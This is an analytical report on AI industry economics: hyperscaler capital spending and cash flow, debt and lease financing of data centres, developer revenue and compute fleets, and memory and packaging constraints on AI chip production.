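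The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter and 84% from a year earlier. Another count totals $203 billion, with lower figures for Amazon and Meta. The difference is probably because Fitzgerald includes finance leases.

Spending in the first three quarters came to more than $515 billion, which leaves $205 to $225 billion for the fourth if the guidance holds. That would be little or no growth on the third quarter. But Amazon's guidance is for cash spending, while Fitzgerald's running total includes Amazon's leases, so fourth-quarter spending could well be higher.

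Microsoft had the money to spend more, but it lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, citing delayed deliveries of capacity from other companies.

The companies have not given capex figures for 2027. Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America's estimate goes up to $1,163 billion, and in August Nvidia's Colette Kress predicted about $1.3 trillion for the five largest hyperscalers. Kress's figure almost exactly matches the old trend, since Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* projects $770 billion for 2026, and 70% growth would bring that to $1.3 trillion. Nvidia has an obvious interest in a high forecast, but it also sees its customers' orders.

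Analysts' consensus forecasts imply that spending growth will fall to about 40% in 2027 and then almost stop, but their earlier forecasts give reason to doubt this. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) reported wide agreement on growth of 36% in 2026, about half the growth the companies now plan. The Next Web (2026) reported that the consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Epoch AI's simple trend was more accurate. It projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the companies spent $156.1 billion. The forecast plateau may only reflect analysts' reluctance to predict unfamiliar levels of spending three years ahead.

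### Running out of cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests anything, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and their cash capex about 70%. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving no free cash flow. The date moves by up to a quarter in either direction depending on which years go into the fit. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports a similar calculation by the investment bank Jefferies, in which AI infrastructure takes 92% of operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023.

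Results since then roughly support this. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's trends had Amazon's turning negative in mid-2026, Alphabet's in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027, so Alphabet's and Meta's turned negative earlier than projected. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion may not be typical, because it included a European fine and the cost of TPUs that Alphabet plans to sell.

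Over the last twelve months, the four companies other than Oracle had $62 billion of cash flow left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The twelve-month figure fell by $88 billion in a single quarter, and another fall of that size would make it negative. Microsoft is the exception among the four, because if Epoch AI's trends continue, its capex won't exceed its cash flow until the third quarter of 2028.

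These companies are still very profitable. When Alphabet buys a server for cash, it deducts the full price from free cash flow immediately, but it deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation, over the roughly six years it expects to use the server. A company with negative free cash flow can therefore keep increasing its spending, but it has to fund each increase with savings, loans or new shares.

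Continuing the old trend in capex would require outside money. Suppose, as a rough starting point, that the five companies' capex and operating cash flow are both $770 billion in 2026. If capex keeps growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, capex will exceed cash flow by about $360 billion in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in 2028. Bank of America expects a shortfall of only about $163 billion in 2027 because it assumes slower capex growth. The companies could probably raise either sum for 2027, but covering a trillion-dollar gap in 2028 would be much harder unless AI increases their cash flow much faster than before.

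Spending is also becoming large compared with whole economies. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year. That is about 3% of US output and nearly 1% of world output, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis. If AI capex kept growing 70% a year and the world economy grew 5% a year, capex would reach 6% to 7% of world output in 2030, equal to about a fifth of US output. Even a very profitable industry would struggle to sustain that growth for four more years, unless AI had by then sped up economic growth itself.

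### Debt, leases and guarantees

So far investors have been willing to fund the spending. The five hyperscalers raised $255 billion in shares and bonds by early June 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). In the first nine months of the year they issued $218 billion of bonds with good credit ratings, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports. In October Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares.

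More of the investment now happens outside the companies' own capex. Meta holds a 20% share of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are funding the remaining 80%, so about $33 billion of construction for Meta is not counted in its capex. At the end of September, Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that have not yet begun. The purchase commitments include energy and inventory as well as equipment, and some run for many years. But they total more than four times Alphabet's capex for 2026, so stopping suddenly would be difficult and expensive.

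Companies without a hyperscaler's cash use more complex financing. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. At the time, its annualized revenue (the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year) was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, almost all of it borrowed by others.

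The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up solely for this deal borrows the money from investors, led by funds that Apollo manages, then buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt in line with the equipment securing it.

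Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees much of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the racks to be sold, and would then cover most of what investors were still owed on $30 billion of the loans. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. The guarantee explains only part of that 2.75-percentage-point difference, because the investors without it are also repaid last.

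The data centres for the same plan are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build them, and Google backs part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth for leading developers. The deal shows that lenders will lend against a young company's expected sales. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of systems by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would require up to about $690 billion.

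Broadcom and Google are strong guarantors partly because the AI business is doing well. If demand fell so far that Anthropic couldn't pay its rent, Broadcom's chip sales and Google's cloud revenue would fall too, so the two companies would have to honour the guarantees when it was hardest to do so. One such deal is small for companies of their size, but the combined liability from twenty might be large.

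Anthropic's lenders also committed their money before market conditions worsened in the autumn. By late October, doubts about returns on data centres and chips had led to a worldwide selloff in AI shares, and borrowing costs had risen, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. SpaceX still agreed a $40 billion lease of AI chips and servers with Apollo.

### What the developers earn and what they pay for computing

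This borrowing makes sense only if customers eventually pay to use the chips. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is the clearest test. According to Epoch AI (2026), their combined annualized revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It has grown much faster than hyperscaler capex, and its growth rate has risen every year.

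Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. In the first half of the year, it had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. In the first half of 2025, it had $1.16 billion in revenue and spent $2.33 billion. Its computing and infrastructure spending nearly quadrupled, but fell from twice its revenue to 55% of it.

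Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. The filing also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge. The charge arose because notes that investors can exchange for Anthropic's shares became more valuable as the company did.

More recent numbers are a little less favourable. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

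Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing than it uses now. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion, presumably because the two count different obligations. At the late-2026 rate of about $40 billion a year, Anthropic would take twenty years to spend $800 billion, but it would take only about two and a half years if its computing bill kept growing 4× a year. The commitments are sensible only if revenue keeps growing very fast for at least a few more years.

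OpenAI has published less about its spending, which has grown about 3× a year. It has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. World capex would have to grow even faster for leading developers to keep quadrupling their computing power for long.

### Do the returns justify the spending?

People often make the investment look hopeless by comparing a year of AI revenue with a year of capex. The blog post *AI Capex Arms Race* says that direct AI revenue covers roughly 15% of AI capex, and cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who calculated that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify what it has built. The two leading developers' revenue in August was about a fifth of the roughly $540 billion that the four largest hyperscalers are spending on AI this year.

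But chips and buildings last for years, so their cost should be spread over the years of use. AI purchases from 2024 to 2026 would cost about $120 to $165 billion a year in depreciation if servers last six years, or $175 to $220 billion if they last only four. These estimates assume that 75% of capex since 2024 went to AI, that all companies split it between servers and buildings as Alphabet does, and that buildings last seven to forty years. They exclude electricity, staff, interest and profit.

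OpenAI and Anthropic alone can't cover the cost of the hardware. Their combined revenue was $105 billion a year in August, and Anthropic spends a little over half of its revenue on computing. The hyperscalers also use their chips for advertising, search and thousands of other customers, whose payments are harder to separate out. So current revenue probably does not yet cover the full cost of the hardware, but it would after another year or two of growth at the recent rate.

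Investors are less patient than this arithmetic requires. After Alphabet announced in October that its cloud revenue had doubled, its shares fell 12.3% in one day, erasing about $500 billion in market value, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading. Of the four largest spenders, only Microsoft's shares rose, and it also has the most cash left over. US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh warned in November that returns could fall after the investment boom.

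In earlier investment cycles, according to S&P Global (2026), companies kept investing, even as credit became more expensive, until the return on the next project no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. Investment then fell for a while. Large American companies have also been spending down their cash reserves, partly to pay for AI, since 2021, when they held a record 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capex. By this reasoning, spending could fall while AI revenue is still growing, because investment depends on the expected return on the next data centre.

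Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so part of their cloud growth comes from money they invested. Their cloud sales are therefore weaker evidence of demand than they appear. Anthropic's own revenue is better evidence, since nearly 12,000 organisations now pay it at least $100,000 a year.

The companies argue that they cannot build fast enough. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in the third quarter, the sixth straight quarter in which its growth sped up, and its backlog of signed orders more than doubled to $578 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI informally estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year and supply 3 to 4×. Rents for old chips are also rising. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai considers underinvesting a much greater risk than overinvesting, which is a reason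 to keep spending even if the average return turns out to be poor.

The evidence clearly favors a further rise in spending in 2027. The hyperscalers have announced increases and signed contracts, they can borrow, and Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for its next quarter shows no drop in orders. It is much less certain whether the rise will be 40% or 70%. Beyond 2027, growth of 70% a year would need either more outside financing than any industry has yet raised, or AI revenue that keeps multiplying and reaches the hyperscalers as cash. Spending will probably grow more slowly by 2028, even if demand for AI stays strong.

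### What flat spending would do

Capacity would keep growing even if spending slowed, because each dollar would still buy more computing power every year. The table assumes that price-performance keeps rising 45% a year, before adjusting for inflation.

| If capex grows by | because | Capacity bought each year grows | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% a year | the trend since 2023 continues | 2.5× | 9 months |
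| 42% a year | analysts are right about 2027 | 2.1× | 12 months |
| 23% a year | companies spend only their operating cash flow | 1.8× | 14 months |
| 0% | spending stays flat | 1.45× | 22 months |

Growth in the stock would slow more gradually. When additions have been growing 2.5× a year, the latest year's purchases make up about 60% of all capacity sold so far. If spending then stopped growing, better price-performance would still make the next year's purchases 1.45 times as large, and the stock would grow 1.9×. It would grow 1.7× in the second year and 1.6× in the third, on its way down to 1.45×. Spending would have to fall by nearly a third in a year to cancel the gain in price-performance, and the world would still add as much capacity as it did the year before.

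Price-performance rises unevenly. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled each year as Blackwell replaced earlier chips. If spending went flat late in a chip generation, the capacity bought each year might hardly grow for a year or more, while a flat year during the switch to Rubin could have little effect on that growth.

Weak demand would probably make chips cheaper too. Nvidia earns a high profit margin and might have to give up some of it to keep selling. Buyers could also turn to custom chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much computing per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times, though both figures are based on the chips' cost to their owners, not a market price. These two chips made up only about 5% of chip spending at the end of 2025. But expensive memory would raise the cost of making any AI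 chip.

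## How does world capacity limit the largest AI developers?

A developer can add computing power faster than the world does only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably did so in 2025 and seem to be doing it again in 2026. Their share is still small enough that they could keep doing this for a few more years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's, and faster growth would require chip production to speed up.

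### How training compute outgrew the chips

The computing that goes into training the largest language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), according to Epoch AI. Sales of capacity have grown only half as fast since 2024. The training compute of a single model is a product of four things:

training compute = chips used × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × length of the run

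Some of these can rise without new chips. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4× longer each year since 2020, which leaves about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4) to come from everything else. Developers also switched to less precise number formats, which brought an eightfold improvement over ten years, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

The gains from longer training runs and smaller number formats are both running out. A developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run risks producing a model that is already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, which developers would reach around 2027 on current trends (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Number formats are already down to 8 bits and can't keep shrinking either.

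A developer could also use a larger share of its own computing capacity for a final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports similarly low shares at two much smaller Chinese developers, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

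The Chinese companies reported their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP count, assuming that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and reaches 15% to 35% of its peak speed during most of the training. The result for MiniMax is uncertain because a single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of its training total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the final runs' share falls to about 12%. These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

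Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the total. Using all of OpenAI's computing for one run would make that run 20 times larger, which is less than two years of growth at 5× a year. No company would go nearly that far, because it would have to stop serving customers and testing ideas.

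The experiments help a developer make sure its methods are right before it pays for a large run, as Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Grok 4 shows the risk of paying for a large run too early. Its developer trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet observers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

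Grok 4's training run is still the largest with a published estimate, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so the fivefold trend mostly describes earlier years. Growth may have slowed since then without anyone outside the companies being able to tell.

### The largest single sites

The record for computing capacity in one data centre has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied the sites' sizes and dates within plausible limits, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year. The table lists some of the past and expected record-holders.

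| Date | Site | Company | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 690,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (expected) | Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million |
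| November 2027 (expected) | Cedar Rapids | QTS | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (expected) | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |

Sites of this size could have kept the largest training runs growing at their past rate until now. At 30% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about nine days. If the largest run grew 5× a year from mid-2025, it would be about 11 times as big as Grok 4's by the end of 2026, and Colossus 2 could finish it in about 100 days.

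Scaling up training runs looks harder over the next year, because Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects the largest sites to return to the trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion open. By October 2027, a training run on the fivefold trend would take about 11 months on Colossus 2, longer than the nine that make economic sense. Developers could get around this by linking several campuses, but so far they have done so rarely and only on a smaller scale. The return to trend may also be incomplete, since the fitted line reaches a little over 5 million H100e by January 2028, compared with Hyperion's 3.7 million.

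World chip supply does not explain the pause, since Colossus 2 holds less than 4% of the roughly 31 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by mid-2026. Supply matters much more for a developer's whole fleet, which also has to run experiments and serve customers.

### How large the developers' fleets are

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time. The power capacity of its data centres tripled from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, then roughly tripled again to 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 0.1, 0.4 and 1.7 million H100e. Computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year while power roughly tripled, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

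The conversion assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia sold. Including its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so one megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's power figures cover only computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other losses, the fleet at the end of 2025 was just over 1 million H100e.

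Epoch AI's estimates for the other developers rest on less direct evidence. The capacities below are in millions of H100e.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× |
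| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× |
| All five | 1.47 | 6.13 | – | 4.2× |

Assuming a one-quarter installation delay, these five developers used 38% of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Other customers used the rest, for example to run smaller companies' models or choose what people see on social media.

### When the headroom runs out

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that the leading developers could use up this headroom within a few years. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025, and that their fleets were growing faster than the world's. He expected their share to keep rising because their revenue and funding were growing so quickly, while hyperscaler capex growth of 70% a year could not increase chip production at the same pace. Their share cannot exceed 100%,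 so eventually either the developers' growth must slow or world production must speed up.

His illustration starts with a share of 20%. If the two developers quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33):

share after t years = 20% × 1.33ᵗ

The share is 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five, doubling in about two and a half years. Spare capacity would run out sooner if other developers grew as fast. All five together would go from 38% to 100% in under three and a half years.

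The starting share is fairly consistent with the estimates Epoch AI published in September. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined 2.9 million H100e was 18% of the capacity running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 24% if it takes two. Even the one-quarter assumption may overstate the share, because some chips wait longer than others. If the stock triples every year, two-thirds of chips wait a year before use, and the rest start immediately, then 56% of the stock is running. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give only 33%. But the estimate leaves out computing that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total.

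The claim that the top five developers use less than half of the world's capacity depends more on guesswork. Google says its cloud business takes about half of its AI computing. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half. Together these make 46% of Google's running fleet, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. The estimate for Meta's laboratory is 52% of the company's running fleet, with a range of 33% to 81%, and is based partly on analysts' offhand remarks in a podcast. If both shares were at the top of their ranges, the five developers would still have used about 48% of the running total with a one-quarter delay. With a two-quarter delay and the middle estimates, they would have used about 47%, since a longer delay also reduces the number of chips that Google and Meta had running. The claim is therefore probably right, but the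 margin is small in the less favourable cases.

The difference in growth rates is the weakest premise because it rests on so few years. OpenAI's fleet grew 3.7× in 2024, about as fast as the world's running stock. It pulled ahead only in 2025, and that depends on the estimation method. Another Epoch AI estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud bills, gives nearly the same total for the end of 2025 (1.64 million H100e) but a higher one for the end of 2024 (0.51 million instead of 0.38 million). By that estimate, OpenAI's fleet grew 3.2× in 2025, no faster than the world's running stock.

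Anthropic's 5.7× is also doubtful, because the 2024 estimate is based on its spending and the 2025 estimate on its power capacity. The 1.4 GW capacity figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. Anthropic's cloud bills were $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If its spending grew steadily over the two years, it would have reached about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. At typical 2025 long-contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, that would rent 0.77 to 0.95 million H100e, or 3.7 to 4.5 times the 2024 fleet.

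The newest spending figures, from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, support the premise better. They show growth of about 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic, compared with 2.6× for the world's capacity. The last row below assumes that a dollar rents as much computing in 2026 as in 2025. This assumption could be wrong in either direction, because rents for older chips have risen but newer chips do more per dollar.

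| Basis | Growth of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Growth of the world's stock | Their share doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Epoch AI's main estimates | 4.9× | 3.2× | 1.6 years |
| 2025, estimated from cloud bills | about 3.5× | 3.2× | about 8 years |
| You's illustration | 4× | 3× | 2.4 years |
| 2026, from spending | about 3.3× | 2.6× | about 3 years |

You's illustration therefore looks reasonable, although the headroom could last much longer if the developers grow only slightly faster than everyone else. His article cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, enough to roughly quadruple its H100e during the year. Their combined share would then be close to 30%.

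Developers will also have to pay more to keep increasing their share of world capacity. Long contracts tie up much of the existing capacity, so developers have to buy out other users or outbid them for new chips. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, whose chips SpaceX's own laboratory could otherwise have used. Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, yet it is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times what long contracts cost in August 2025. Differences in contract length may explain some of the increase, but the price suggests that little capacity is available at short notice.

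### What continued quadrupling would cost

Once the developers' share stops rising, their fleets can quadruple each year only if the world's stock does. Additions must then grow 4× a year as well, and buyers would have to cover whatever part of that growth better chips do not. Price-performance has risen 1.3× to 1.5× a year, depending on the period and method, so the required growth in capex is

4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.7× a year, up to 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1× a year

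compared with about 1.7× now. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach $7 to $9.5 trillion in 2029, or between a fifth and a little more than a quarter of current US output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

The first year would need an even larger increase. At the current pace, the previous year's additions make up about 62% of the stock. To quadruple the stock, the next year's additions would have to equal three times the existing total, or almost five times the previous year's additions. Even with better chips, capital spending that year would have to be 3.3 to 3.8 times the previous year's.

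If additions to world capacity instead keep growing 2.5× a year, the developers' fleets will eventually grow at that rate too, doubling every nine months rather than every six. Growth in training compute would then slow as well. Training runs are already about as long as they can usefully be, so training compute could keep growing 5× a year only if final runs used a larger share of each fleet every year, and those chips are also needed for experiments and for serving customers.

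OpenAI's plans suggest its growth will slow slightly. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5× a year from 2025, down from about 3× a year before that. Growth would slow even though OpenAI could still take over more of the world's chips.

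## Are packaging and memory holding back chip production?

Shortages of packaging and memory have limited the production of AI chips since at least late 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the processors, could not package enough of them in late 2024 and early 2025. As it added packaging lines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcest part, and it probably still is. The three companies that make HBM expect memory to stay scarce through at least 2028, though they profit from the shortage.

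### The last steps in making a chip

An AI chip combines one or more processor dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a disc called a wafer, with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is made of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies piled on top of one another so that a lot of memory fits close to the processor. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks. TSMC makes the processor dies 12 to 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The chip designer buys the HBM from a memory company.

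About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC joins the processor dies and memory stacks in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and a single missing part delays the whole chip. The dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. Testing then takes three to four times as long for Blackwell as for Hopper, and could take up to seven times as long for Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

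Each part has few suppliers. South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM, and SK hynix has almost half the market by the investment bank Nomura's estimate, as Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reported. TSMC controls almost all CoWoS capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says TSMC already makes packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and doubts that anyone else can, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Chip designers also have good reason to avoid an unproven packaging supplier, because a faulty package wastes the working dies and expensive memory inside it.

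Packaging capacity takes less time to add than memory capacity. New packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). A new memory plant needs a building and a cleanroom before any tools can go in. Micron expects the first wafers from its current expansion in mid-2027 and a meaningful effect on the market a few quarters later (*Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*, The Business Times, 2026). Most of the increase in Micron's construction spending for fiscal 2027 is for cleanrooms that will open in late 2028 or later.

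### How Epoch AI traced the shortage

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its HBM (measured by value), but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. If they need more wafers, they can outbid makers of phones and PCs. But they already use nearly all the packaging and memory, so to get more they have to wait for suppliers to increase production.

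The calculation starts with the number of chips each designer sold, from the sales data described earlier. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI adds chips and parts that piled up in inventory, since these also used up supply. It then works out how much of each part those chips needed. For packaging,

share of supply used = (chips made ÷ good packages per wafer) ÷ wafers available

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took year-end estimates from the trade publications SemiWiki and TrendForce and drew straight lines between them. With the eight-week delay included, this gives 580,000 to 625,000 wafers available for chips shipped in 2025.

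Many of the inputs are uncertain, including the share of packages that work and the price of HBM. Epoch AI gave each of them a range and a most likely value, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for every input and calculates the shares. For the published dataset, it did this 10,000 times and reported the median and a range that contains 90% of the results.

Small changes in the inputs greatly affect the calculated share of wafer supply that chip designers use. In an invented example, designers make 6 million chips, each wafer yields 12 good packages, and 600,000 wafers are available, so the designers use 83% of the supply. If each wafer yields 11 good packages instead, they use 91%.

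Epoch AI's own estimates differ by about that much. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the four designers' share of CoWoS at roughly 80% to 85%, down from nearly all of it in late 2024 and early 2025. The lower figure may describe only the later part of 2025, or it may come from a revised model. The simulation also draws each input independently, which makes the ranges too narrow if several estimates are wrong in the same direction.

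The HBM figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than the packaging figure. For packaging, Epoch AI compares the designers' use with what TSMC could have produced, so a share near 100% means that few lines stood idle. For HBM, it compares their purchases with the size of the market, which Micron estimated at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. AI chips are almost the only products that use HBM, so their designers would account for most of those sales even if the memory companies had spare capacity. Sold-out production and rising prices are better evidence that HBM is scarce.

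In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to buyers other than the four designers. Many were Chinese companies stockpiling before American export controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped these Chinese companies an estimated 7 million stacks, worth $1.4 billion, in December. The four designers' share jumped in the next quarter, and by the second half of 2025 they were buying nearly all HBM. Nvidia's share rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to more than 75% at the end of 2025.

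Part of that growth cannot be repeated. The four designers' spending on HBM rose by around $20 billion in 2025, while the whole market grew by only $17 billion, according to Micron. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but they suggest that the designers were partly buying memory that used to go to others. Almost no other buyers are left to displace, so further growth has to come from producing more memory or using less of it per chip.

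### What the parts cost

The four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. These totals cover processor dies, memory, packaging, circuit boards and final assembly, but not servers or networks. Memory's share of the cost rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025, mainly because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200.

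Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, and components accounted for roughly a quarter of that. Most of the rest went to the chip designers as profit or covered their research and other costs.

Higher component prices therefore have a limited effect on the growth of computing capacity. If memory cost $11 billion in 2024 (half the total), it cost about $31 billion in 2025, or 16% of chip spending. Doubling its price would raise chip prices by about 16% if designers passed on exactly the extra cost. A dollar that would otherwise have bought 45% more computing than the year before would then buy 25% more. That loss is noticeable, but the larger risk is that designers can't get enough memory at any price.

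Higher packaging prices would affect chip prices even less. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC is considering raising packaging prices by 10% to 20%. TSMC has not confirmed the report. Even if packaging made up all non-memory component costs, a 20% increase would add only about 2% to the price of a chip.

### Packaging capacity through 2027

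TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity about fivefold in two years. The figures up to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI used. For the later years, the lower figure for 2026 and the higher one for 2027 come from TrendForce, and the others come from Taiwan's *China Times*. The 2026 and 2027 figures may not all refer to the end of the year.

| Year-end | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
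| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 | 106,000–130,000 | 1.5–1.9× |
| 2027 (planned) | 200,000–227,000 | 1.5–2.1× |

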